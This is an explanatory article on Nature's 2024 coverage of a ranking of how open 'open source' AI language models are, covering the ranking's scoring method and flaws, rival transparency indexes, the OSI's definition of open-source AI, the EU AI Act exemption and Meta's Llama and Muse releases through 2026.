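# Nature's coverage of open-source AI and the 2024 openness ranking

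## What did Nature report in June 2024?

On 19 June 2024, *Nature* published "Not all 'open source' AI models are actually open: here's a ranking", a news article by Elizabeth Gibney, and corrected it the same day. The article covers *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), a study by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands. They examined 40 language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose makers called them "open" or "open source", and ranked them by how much the makers had disclosed. Models from small research groups ranked highest. Meta, Google and Microsoft let outsiders download their models but withheld most of the information about how they had made them. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, lists the article in its press coverage with *Nature*'s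 summary that many of the models "claim to be open, but restrict access to code and training data".

*Nature* printed a table of six of the 40 models with the article. The table below shows the marks the two researchers gave those six on five of the 14 features they judged. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, a preprint is a paper its authors have posted without peer review, and an API is an interface through which other programs can send the model requests. The data and weights in the table are those of the base model, before the extra training that turns it into a chatbot.

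| Model | Maker | Code | Training data | Weights | Preprint | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloomZ | BigScience | open | open | open | open | open |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | Allen Institute for AI | open | open | open | open | partial |
| Mistral 7B-Instruct | Mistral AI | partial | closed | open | partial | open |
| Orca 2 | Microsoft | closed | closed | partial | partial | partial |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | Google DeepMind | partial | closed | partial | partial | closed |
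| Llama 3 Instruct | Meta | closed | closed | partial | closed | partial |

Llama 3 did no better on the other nine features. According to *How Open Are Open Models?*, a newsletter summary of the study, neither Llama 3 nor its predecessor, Llama 2, earned a single "open" mark. Some retellings exaggerated the contrast between models. DailyAI's *The rise of ‘open source’ AI models* (2024), a news report published five days after Gibney's, covers the same six models but lists the APIs for Orca 2 and Llama 3 and the papers for Gemma as closed, where the researchers marked them "partial". It also lists BloomZ as open on every criterion, although BloomZ fell short on three of the 14, including its licence.

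### What goes into a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, called the training data. They write code that has the model repeatedly predict the next word and, after each prediction, slightly adjusts the numbers that produced it, called weights. A large model has billions of weights, and they determine its output. Anyone who has the weights and a short program to run them can use the model without the training data or the training code.

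At this stage the model only continues text. To turn it into a chatbot that follows requests, its makers train it further, which is called instruction tuning. They may show it requests paired with good answers, or ask people which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred one. For Llama 2, Meta used more than a million such comparisons and did not release them. Instruction tuning needs its own data and produces a new set of weights, so a maker can publish or withhold two sets of data and two sets of weights, as well as the code and documentation.

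The maker of a closed model keeps all of this private, and people can use the model only through the maker's service. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that its users are not dealing with the language model alone. A commercial service may add hidden instructions, filters and web search, and an outsider cannot tell which of these shaped a given answer.

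### Open source in software and in AI

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. Software is open source if its licence lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute that code. For years, the only test was whether the OSI had approved the licence. This worked because anyone with the source code had all they needed to see how the program worked, alter it and run the result.

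No single part of a language model does the job that source code does in ordinary software. The training code does not reveal what the model learned, and nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code. Rebuilding the model would also take the training data, and computing power that only a handful of corporations and governments can afford. Makers have reasons to withhold the data, since rivals could learn from it and copyright holders could sue over it. Widder, Whittaker and West argue more broadly, in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, November 2024), that people often wrongly apply the software idea of openness to AI.

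Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worry that if the licence remains the only test, a company could put an approved licence on its weights, disclose nothing else and still call the model open source. They prefer the term "open weight" for a model whose weights are available but most other information about it is not. The central charge in Gibney's article is open-washing, which Liesenfeld defines in *Towards meaningful open AI*, an essay from the same year, as using words like "open" for marketing without giving meaningful insight into a system's code, data or architecture. The two researchers compare it to what happened to fair-trade coffee, a grassroots scheme that they say Starbucks and Nestlé adopted as a marketing tool and diluted. They expect large AI companies to press for a similarly weak standard of openness.

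### The findings

Gibney reported only on the text models, but the paper also covers six image generators. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse looked for public evidence on 14 features of each model, including code, data, documentation and access, and rated the model open, partially open or closed on each one. Llama, Gemma and other models whose makers had released little or nothing beyond the weights were in roughly the bottom third of the ranking.

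OLMo and BloomZ were at the other end of the ranking. OLMo comes from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and BloomZ from BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers. Both groups had documented their training data and published their code with far less money than Meta or Google, so a lack of resources cannot explain why the large companies disclosed so little. Their greater legal exposure might, because a company with a commercial product and a large legal budget is a more tempting target for a copyright suit than a research consortium. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suspect that makers describe their data vaguely to avoid legal scrutiny.

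Gibney also reported the researchers' finding that peer review has gone "out of fashion". Companies now tend to announce a model in a blog post with a table of test scores, sometimes alongside a preprint that contains little about the data. The researchers call this "release by blogpost" and write that without documentation and peer review it is "little more than pseudoscience". The marks support the claim that peer review has declined, though not the charge of pseudoscience. The online version of the ranking later grew to 45 models, of which only BloomZ and OpenChat, a model from Tsinghua University, had full marks for a peer-reviewed paper. One more had a partial mark, and the rest, including the top-ranked OLMo, had none.

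Dingemanse told *Nature* that openness matters to science because other researchers must be able to reproduce a result. The risk to reproducibility is clearest with closed models. Many research teams had built their work on OpenAI's davinci models, which the company later withdrew. A model can also change while its name stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues note that the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of identifying prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions, and the GPT-3.5 versions compared are no longer available. Open weights largely solve this problem because a researcher can keep a copy of the exact model and run it again years later, although differences in hardware and software can still affect the results.

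A researcher who wants to know why a model does well needs more than its weights. In *'Open-washing' generative AI*, Radboud University's press statement on the study, Dingemanse gives the example of the claim that a chatbot can pass the bar exam. Passing is much less impressive if the training data contained the questions and answers, and nobody can check that without knowing what was in the data. This is also true of Llama, even though anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download its weights.

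The subject was also timely because the European Union's new AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. Dingemanse told *Nature* that the term "open source" would take on "unprecedented legal weight" in the EU.

### Comments and company replies

Gibney asked two outsiders about the study, and both approved of it. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, said it cut through much of the hype in the debate. Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, called the sliding scale from open to closed useful and practical. Neither was a likely critic, since Birhane is known for auditing AI training data and the paper cites four of her publications, while OpenUK published Liesenfeld's essay on the study that same year. The article did not include a sceptic's view of the 14 features or of the decision to count them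 equally.

Google replied that it chooses its words carefully and calls Gemma "open", not "open source". It had taken this position when it launched the model four months earlier. Google explained in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) that an "open model" comes with free access to the weights, on terms that may not qualify as an open-source licence. Gemma's terms, for instance, required users to avoid harmful uses. Microsoft told *Nature* that it tries to be precise about what it makes available. Meta did not respond.

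Google's answer is somewhat persuasive. The press statement's full headline names Google and Meta among companies that "feign openness", but Google had avoided the term "open source" and explained why. Gemma was in the ranking because the researchers included models described only as "open". Their complaint that Google disclosed little about Gemma's data still stands, but a charge of false labelling fits Meta much better. Meta introduced both Llama 2 and Llama 3 as the next generation of its "open source large language model". The paper quotes those announcements and similar ones from companies such as Mistral and Alibaba, but none from Google or Microsoft.

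### Can outsiders "inspect or customize" an open-weight model?

Gibney described "open weight" models as ones that outside researchers can access and use but cannot "inspect or customize". Taken literally, this is wrong, because researchers can both inspect and customize them.

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples to change how it behaves. This is very common. Google's terms for Gemma allowed users to create and publish their own variants from the start, and by April 2026 they had made more than 100,000, according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026). Orca 2, which Microsoft made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2, is a counterexample in *Nature*'s own table to the claim that open-weight models cannot be customized. More than a dozen other entries in the ranking also started from a version of Llama, and the paper complains that small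 developers "plug-and-play" models from Meta or Mistral and inherit their lack of transparency.

Open weights also let researchers inspect a model, within limits. Michaelov and colleagues describe a test of whether a model's text fits the physical world. In the test, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something to replace it. The researcher checks whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". A closed chatbot returns only its answer, so the researcher can't make this comparison. With the weights, a researcher can read the probability of each word and examine the calculations inside the model. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are enough for testing and comparing models, and for much of the research into how they work.

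Outsiders cannot, however, inspect how the makers produced the model. Studying the influence of training data usually requires the data itself, and sometimes copies of the model saved partway through training. The Open Source Initiative likewise says that without the training code or those intermediate copies, an auditor cannot find out when a bias entered the model. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, uses wording close to Gibney's but more careful. He grants that users can run these models and train them further, but denies that they are transparent or "fully customizable" in the way that open-source software is. *Nature* probably meant the same. As printed, though, its sentence would mislead a scientist choosing a model for an experiment, because it rules out the two things that set Llama and Gemma apart from ChatGPT.

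### How many makers keep their training data vague?

The other, smaller discrepancy concerns training data. Gibney wrote that around half of the models come with only generic descriptions of theirs. Meta's description for Llama 2 is typical. It mentions "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and adds that none of it came from Meta's own products. According to the paper, however, only "most models in the bottom half" of the ranking lack anything more specific. With 40 models in the ranking, that could be as few as 11 of the bottom 20, or little more than a quarter of the total.

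The ranking's marks are closer to *Nature*'s figure. In the 45-model version, 24 models have a closed mark for the base model's training data. Eighteen of these are among the 22 lowest-ranked models, which agrees with the paper, and the other six rank higher, outside the group the paper's sentence covers. A closed mark is not quite the same as a generic description, and this later version includes models released after Gibney wrote. Still, "around half" seems a fair estimate of how many models had undisclosed training data, though the paper never gives that number.

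## How was the ranking made, and why did Llama rank so low?

Llama ranked low because Meta had released its weights and little else, and weights account for only two of the 14 features in the ranking. Llama 3 earned partial marks on five features and nothing on the other nine, for a total of 2.5 points out of 14. The top model, OLMo, scored 12.5. No reweighting of the features could put Llama 3 above OLMo, though it could much more easily change the order of the models between them.

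### From a 2023 leaderboard to 14 features

Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse introduced the leaderboard behind the ranking in *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), a short conference paper. They were looking for alternatives to ChatGPT that scientists could depend on. Three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI had shut off access to Codex, an older model, with three days' notice. The researchers counted at least 100 papers whose reproducibility this undermined. They found 15 projects that aimed to be open and judged each on 13 features. BloomZ and Open Assistant, a chatbot whose instruction-tuning data came from volunteers, ranked highest. None of the 15 projects had a peer-reviewed paper at the time.

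The 2024 study kept the 13 features and added the model card, a standard summary of how a model works and how it performed in tests.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Availability | training code; base model's training data; base model's weights; instruction-tuning data; instruction-tuned weights |
| Documentation | code documentation; architecture; preprint; peer-reviewed paper; model card; data sheet describing the training data |
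| Access and licensing | installable software package; API; licence |

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse searched the web for text generators whose makers advertised them as open source. They relied only on what the makers had published, so the ranking measures how much a maker discloses and would not reveal false disclosures.

Anyone can propose a mark of open, partial or closed, with a link to the evidence, and a domain expert reviews each proposal before publication. Liesenfeld and colleagues keep the files in a public repository, so a company that objects to a mark can submit a correction.

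For the six image generators, the researchers replaced the two instruction-tuning features with two others: whether the maker documents any hidden watermark in the images, and whether it documents any filtering of users' requests. A maker earns full marks for explaining its filter or for stating that it has none. Stable Diffusion was by far the most open of the six, but its case shows that a high openness score doesn't guarantee quality. Liesenfeld recounts that because the LAION image dataset behind the model was public, Abeba Birhane and others could audit the dataset, and they found problematic material that led to revisions and retractions.

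### BloomZ and Llama 2 compared

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse demonstrate their method on BloomZ and Llama 2. BigScience published the code for training, fine-tuning and running BloomZ, while Meta published only scripts for running Llama 2. BigScience documented the base model's training data in detail, as well as the instruction-tuning data, which is a collection of prompts and datasets in 46 languages. Meta gave one vague sentence about the base data and kept its human comparisons private. Anyone could download BloomZ's weights, but Meta made people fill in a form first, so Llama 2's weights earned only a partial mark.

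The documentation differs just as much. Meta released no training code, so it had no documentation for it. It described Llama 2's architecture on company web pages and in a single preprint, with less detail than BigScience gave for its own model. BigScience's researchers wrote several preprints and peer-reviewed papers about their model, including an estimate of the carbon emissions from training it. Both models have a model card, but Llama's contains nothing about training data, and only BloomZ has a data sheet.

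The two models are closer on access. Neither maker offered an installable package. BloomZ had an open API, whereas Meta's required people to sign up. By August 2025, however, the European Open Source AI Index, the database that replaced the leaderboard, listed BloomZ's API as paused.

BigScience released BloomZ's code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and its weights under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which allows free use but forbids listed harmful uses. BigScience (2022) wrote that it wanted the licence to be open and permissive while "striving for responsible use of the Model". Meta's own licence for Llama 2 also restricts harmful uses. The paper notes that RAIL requires people who generate text with the model to state that a machine wrote it, whereas Meta's licence only requires them not to claim that a human did, so they can let readers assume a human wrote it.

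### Turning marks into scores

The researchers gave 1 point for each open mark, 0.5 for a partial mark and 0 for a closed one, and added up the 14 results. The table below applies this scoring to the six models that *Nature* printed. The "five features" column gives subtotals for only the marks in *Nature*'s table. The full scores come from the later, 45-model version of the ranking.

| Model | Base weights only | Licence only | Five features (out of 5) | Full score (out of 14) |
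|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloomZ | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 12 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B-Instruct | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Orca 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

Ranking the models by *Nature*'s five features gives the same order as using all 14, except that BloomZ and OLMo change places. Ranking them by a single feature can give a very different order. On weights alone, Mistral 7B ties with BloomZ and OLMo, and on the licence alone it ranks above BloomZ, even though Mistral AI disclosed nothing useful about the model's training data.

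The researchers argue against judging openness by a single feature. They write that almost half of the text generators look open if one considers only the weights, but only a handful do if one considers only instruction tuning. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant argued, using Mistral as the example, that users without the data and code cannot exercise several of the freedoms open source is supposed to provide, however open the licence on the weights.

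### Does the result depend on equal weighting?

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse gave all 14 features the same weight for simplicity and transparency. They acknowledge that this is a choice, and suggest counting training data and instruction tuning more heavily where those matter most. Equal weighting has odd results. OpenChat and Open Assistant both scored 9.5 in the online version, although OpenChat was marked closed for both its base data and its instruction-tuning data, while Open Assistant was marked open for both. If those two features counted double, Open Assistant would be two points ahead.

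Llama 3.1 scored 4 points, up from Llama 3's 2.5, mostly because Meta now offered an installable software package, which earned a full point. Its training data was still marked "closed". The package, a convenience for programmers, counted for as much as full disclosure of the training data would have.

Practitioners do not regard the features as equally important either. Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) praise a study of music-generating AI, modelled on the ranking, that surveyed researchers in the field. Those researchers considered open code, weights and documentation more essential than some of the other features.

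Several features also overlap, so a maker can lose points twice for one decision. Meta withheld its training code, for example, and so also lost the point for documenting it. A company that keeps its data secret is unlikely to publish a data sheet, and a team with a peer-reviewed paper will usually have a preprint as well. Six of the 14 features concern documentation, which favours academic groups because writing papers is part of their job. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse score code and its documentation separately because published code may be too poorly explained for anyone to reuse or extend.

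None of these objections changes Llama's position much. OLMo and BloomZ each scored at least as high as Llama 3 on all 14 features, so both would rank level with or above it under any weighting. The same is true of Orca 2, which Microsoft built on Llama 2. Even if Llama 3 had received full marks for both sets of weights despite Meta's download form, it would have had 3.5 points, the same as Gemma and Orca 2. In the actual ranking, only two of the 45 models scored lower than Llama 3, and both were built on Llama 2.

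### Marks that do not match the written rules

Some of the marks do not fit the criteria in the paper's appendix. A full mark for the base model's weights requires the maker to share the weights and open the training procedure completely to inspection. Mistral 7B has the full mark even though its code is marked partial and its data closed. Mixtral, a larger model from the same company, has it with no open code at all. The researchers seem to have asked only whether people could freely download the weights, which is how the European Open Source AI Index now words the question. Under the written rule, Mistral 7B would lose half a point and no longer tie with BloomZ on weights.

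The licence rule is more contentious. In 2023 only a true open-source licence earned full marks. The 2024 appendix also gives full marks to a RAIL licence, although the OSI's definition of open source does not allow a licence to restrict how people use the software. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that, except for systems that pose minimal risk, RAIL licences may suit AI better because they regulate harmful uses. That is a reasonable case for RAIL as a policy, but restricting use does not make a model more open.

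The term also covers very different licences. "Open RAIL" licences permit free use and redistribution within the listed restrictions, according to *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, an article by the RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences. Other licences that could count as RAIL, such as the one for Meta's language model OPT-175, permit only research. Read literally, the appendix would give that licence full marks too.

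The researchers do not appear to have applied the new rule to BloomZ, whose licence has only a partial mark in the online version. A full mark would have raised BloomZ to 12.5 points, level with OLMo. They have since moved back towards the OSI's position. In a guide to the index, Dingemanse (2024) says that neither BloomZ nor Llama is fully under an OSI-approved licence, though he still calls BloomZ's claim to be open source "well-founded". The index's licence question now refers only to OSI-approved licences.

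A model's licence can also conflict with the terms on its data. In their 2023 paper, Liesenfeld and colleagues pointed out that the Falcon models, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, include material from the Baize project, which prohibits commercial use, but that the institute advertised Falcon for "research and commercial utilization". Falcon-40B-Instruct has a full mark for its licence in the online version. That is hard to defend, since raters following the appendix should go by the most restrictive licence when there are several.

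Liesenfeld and Dingemanse do not report testing how often two people working separately would give the same mark. This matters most for "partial", which covers anything from a sign-up form to a preprint that leaves out half the system. Readers can follow the link behind a mark and dispute it, which partly offsets the problem. Still, the half-point gap between OLMo and BloomZ is too small to establish that OLMo is more open.

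The researchers care most about training data, but they admit that they are "only scraping the surface" when they check it. Even the makers of the most open models often describe their data without sharing it, sometimes because of licensing restrictions. They also tend to give little detail about how they cleaned the data or fed it into training. Companies may train a model in several stages or on conversations with users, which makes the data harder to trace. An "open" mark for data therefore doesn't guarantee that another team could rebuild the model. The researchers also accept that some datasets need private checks before release, in case they contain images of child sexual abuse.

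### A second measure: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

A Stanford-led team has scored AI companies on transparency since October 2023. Its Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators, which cover the data, labour and computing power behind a company's main model, the model's abilities and risks, and its distribution and use after release. In the first edition, Llama 2 came top among ten companies' models with 54 out of 100, according to *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The following year, the same model was near the bottom of Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's ranking.

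Meta did better in the Stanford ranking partly because the Stanford team compared it with companies such as OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which mostly sold access to closed models, and not with the makers of OLMo. But Hugging Face, a partner in the BloomZ project, also scored below Meta, so the choice of indicators probably mattered too. Of the original 100 indicators, 35 concerned distribution and use, including usage policies, and 33 concerned the model itself, including tests for risks. A company can publish a lot on these subjects without revealing its training data.

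Liesenfeld and Dingemanse criticised the index because outsiders could not examine or contest its individual data points, although they can do so in the leaderboard. The Stanford team did let companies contest their scores before publication, and the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), now links to the companies' transparency reports.

The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and scored 13 companies, with an average of about 41. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025. Mistral AI lost 37 points, more than two-thirds of its earlier score.

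The team revised the indicators for 2025 and made several harder to satisfy, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable. But the harder indicators alone are unlikely to explain Meta's loss of 29 points, because Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost only two to six points under the same revision.

The 2025 results also support the distinction between releasing weights and explaining how a model was made. Wan and colleagues found that companies with open main models scored higher on average than the rest, but this was because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. The other three, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, averaged 30, lower than the average of about 40 for Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, whose main models were closed.

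## Who decides now whether an AI model is open source?

No single authority decides whether an AI model is open source. The OSI published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024, the EU AI Act contains a legal test, and Dingemanse and Liesenfeld continue to grade models in the European Open Source AI Index. Llama does badly under all three, but they give different results for other models. BloomZ is near the top of the index, but its licence doesn't meet the OSI's definition. Mistral 7B's licence meets the EU's condition, although Mistral AI withheld the training data.

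### What the OSI requires

The OSI announced its definition on 28 October 2024, after years of discussion among people from more than 35 countries, according to Gizmodo's *What does open source AI actually mean*. Under the text that the Open Source Initiative adopted, anyone must be free to use an AI system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, without asking permission. The maker therefore has to release whatever a developer would want in order to modify the system. In ordinary software that is the source code. For AI, the OSI lists three things:

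- the complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it, under an OSI-approved licence
- the weights and other settings, under terms the OSI approves
- enough information about the training data for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system"

The maker must describe all the data but does not have to share all of it. The description must cover how the maker obtained, selected, labelled and filtered the data, and list where others can find or buy whatever is available. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* allows for data that nobody may share, such as patient records. The description should then be good enough for a hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The OSI is not quite consistent about data that anyone may copy. It states in its answers that makers must share such data, but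 the definition requires only a list of publicly available data and where to get it.

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. OLMo passed, as did Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. BLOOM, the base model of BloomZ, would probably have passed with a different licence. Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, failed because of missing components, restrictive terms or both. The OSI does not treat these results as certification and will not review individual models in future, so a company can call its model open source without the OSI ruling on the claim.

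### Should the training data be compulsory?

While the OSI was still drafting its definition, Julia Ferraioli argued in a discussion on its forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, that an open-source AI system must come with its data. Others agreed. One warned that "data information" could end up describing data that users could never obtain, and wrote that if good open datasets are scarce, people should put time and money into making more of them instead of weakening the requirement. Dingemanse cited *What's In My Big Data?*, a project that searched large open training datasets and found they contained material from well-known tests of language models.

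The OSI's main reply is that the law in many countries lets developers train on material they may not republish. All Things Open, a publication for open-source developers, gives the example of the EU, whose copyright exceptions for text and data mining permit training but not redistribution. The OSI argues that if open-source developers could use only data they were free to republish, they would be stuck in a tiny niche while makers of closed models trained on everything else.

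Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director at the time, also raised the case of Pythia. EleutherAI had trained it on the Pile, a public dataset that its hosts later took down after a copyright complaint. Maffulli suggested that under a strict data rule, Pythia might have been open source for a few months and then lost that status, with no change to the model. Another participant answered that losing source material is a serious problem for any project, and someone else linked to a surviving, preprocessed copy of the dataset.

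The case for withholding training data is strong for medical records but weaker for a general chatbot, whose makers collect most of their text from the web and may have commercial or legal reasons to call it unshareable. The definition requires a detailed description of unshareable data, but nobody has to show that the description is sufficient. A forum participant proposed testing this by having an organisation rebuild a model from what its maker had published. Maffulli did not expect anyone to try. He wrote that retraining is expensive and never produces an identical system, and that in practice people modify models by fine-tuning them. Ferraioli "vehemently" disagreed, arguing that a retrained model should at least behave the same way statistically and that wider adoption depends on people being able to retrain.

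Even the strictest defenders of software freedom had not settled the question. The OSPO Alliance (2025), which helps organisations manage open-source software, quoted two of them in a presentation on the definition. The Free Software Foundation would call an application trained on private medical data "nonfree", but thought using it could be "ethically excusable". Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy did not know whether respecting users' rights requires public training data, and expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade. The presentation also covered the opposite complaint, that the OSI asks for too much. Developers have made thousands of Llama variants without Meta's training code, so the code can hardly be essential for modifying a model.

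### A pass mark or a score?

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse object to any yes-or-no test. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, they warn that a licence and its definition give corporate lobbyists "a single pressure point". To score better on a graded scale covering many features, a company would have to disclose more about each one.

Maffulli thought that grading would help the companies. He wrote that for 26 years firms had argued that openness comes in degrees, so that they could use a valuable label without granting the freedoms behind it. His example was Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative of the early 2000s. To the OSI, a model that almost qualifies is not open source. Maffulli invited the researchers to add a pass-or-fail column to their table. The OSI repeated the argument in a later blog post, *There are no “Degrees of Open”*, which rejects the idea that a system can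 be "80% open".

Dingemanse conceded that regulators probably need a strict definition, preferably one that requires data, and that BloomZ's restrictive licence could disqualify it. But as researchers, he and Liesenfeld can learn a lot from a well-documented model whatever its licence forbids. By then the two sides were mostly describing different needs, since a regulator deciding whether to grant an exemption needs a threshold, while a researcher choosing a model needs to know which parts are missing.

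According to the analyst firm RedMonk, the G7 group of rich democracies has a four-tier scale based on a model's weights, two kinds of code, the training data and any restrictions on use. The top tier is "Open Source AI with Open Data", which gives people who insist on open data a separate label from plain "Open Source AI", one tier below.

In *'Open source' AI isn't truly open*, published in *Nature* in March 2025, Maffulli (2025) argued that many firms misuse the term and that researchers must resist this because they depend on transparency and replicability. Dingemanse had made much the same argument in Gibney's article nine months earlier. The argument is slightly awkward for the OSI, which defends its data rule partly on the grounds that even a model's creators struggle to replicate its training. A scientist who wants to replicate a result exactly has more reason to side with Ferraioli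 than with the OSI.

### What the EU AI Act exempts

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse based their warning about a possible loophole for models labelled open source on a February 2024 draft of the AI Act. The final Act, which the EU published in July 2024, contains an exemption for open-source models. It matters most for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Makers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model, but makers of open-source models are exempt from both requirements.

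To qualify, a maker must use a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Act does not require it to release the training data or training code, but it still needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of what it trained the model on. That summary is much less detailed than what the OSI requires, which is enough information for a skilled person to build a similar system, but it is more than Meta disclosed about Llama 2.

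The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is in this category. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, so that model could not have qualified for the exemption under any licence.

In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on which licences count as open source. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires people to buy a separate licence for particular commercial uses. Llama's licence has such a user limit, so the smaller Llama models would not qualify either. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission interprets the rules it enforces.

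Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from its rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's original November 2025 proposal for those amendments did not change the open-source conditions.

The loophole therefore doesn't cover Llama, but it still covers the kind of release that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse feared, one with an approved licence and little explanation.

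### The European Open Source AI Index

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched the index in February 2025. It is based on 15 features, up from 14 in the 2024 ranking, and also covers code, video and audio models. Visitors can filter the entries, compare models side by side and read guides for particular purposes, such as teaching. The researchers compare it to the World Press Freedom Index, which also combines several kinds of evidence into one ranking.

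By August 2026 the main list had more than 120 entries, apparently ordered from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, and Apertus, Switzerland's national model, were at the top, followed by BloomZ and OLMo. Llama 4 was about two-thirds of the way down, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 were lower. Many neighbouring entries seem to be tied, so a difference of a few places means little.

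Meta also had two entries in the top 20, the speech-recognition system Omnilingual ASR and the small language model MobileLLM. The company can evidently document a model well, but it has done so more for research projects than for its flagship products.

Verdicts on newer models are mixed at best. In December 2025, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld welcomed Mistral 3 as a high-performance European model that helps organisations keep control of their data, but they found it "lightweight on openness". The largest version, Mistral Large 3, ranked below Llama 4 in the August list. Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton, ranked last. The researchers had accused it of setting "a new record in open-washing".

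A model can meet the OSI's definition and still rank low in the openness index. LLM360's CrystalCoder passed the OSI's trial, yet the project's Crystal entry was near the bottom of the index, below Llama 2. The index gives credit for papers, instruction tuning and ease of access as well as for the components that the OSI requires, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a model with published code and well-described data seems very unlikely to be less open than Llama 2 in any sense that matters to a scientist.

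### Meta's case for Llama

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that developers want to adapt a model to their own needs, run it where their data is safe and avoid depending on a single supplier, and that Llama let them do all of this. He compared Llama to Linux, the open-source operating system that displaced closed rivals. The Verge's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) reported that Llama did not meet the OSI's standard. Meta's position was that no single definition of open-source AI exists and that older ones do not capture the models' complexity.

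The many variants of Llama are good evidence that access to the weights brings real benefits, but the argument does not answer critics' complaints about the undisclosed training data and the licence. A company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission to use Llama 3, a condition also listed in *The Open Source AI Lie*, a critical blog post. Gizmodo adds that the Llama licences limited the use of the models to improve other language models and banned various harmful or illegal uses. Few developers would reach the user limit, but a licence with such terms would not count as open source for ordinary software, so Meta cannot attribute the whole dispute to the novelty of AI. OpenUK's *AI Openness*, a report from July 2026, credits Llama 2 with shifting the industry towards openness but describes it as "never open source but open innovation".

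Meta changed course twice in 2026. In April it introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that open-source models would follow. In August Meta released the first of these, Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights. Meta said it was "open sourcing the model weights" under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI*. In an accompanying essay, quoted in Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote that American open-source models should be the best in the world and called for removing hurdles that hold them back.

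Amanda Brock of OpenUK, who had welcomed the 2024 ranking, saw Meta's Glimmer as a marked improvement on Llama. She said that Glimmer had a true open-source licence with no commercial restrictions, but noted that it was not fully open source because Meta had released only the weights (Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

In October Meta went back to a licence of its own for a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters, whose weights it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2 of Muse Spark, which was once closed. The new licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. If everyone else must pay or ask, the licence would probably fail the Commission's test, as Llama's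 would. Meta did call this model "open-weight", the term that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had recommended. Its more advanced Muse Wonder stays closed, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

### Open weights and open source in 2026

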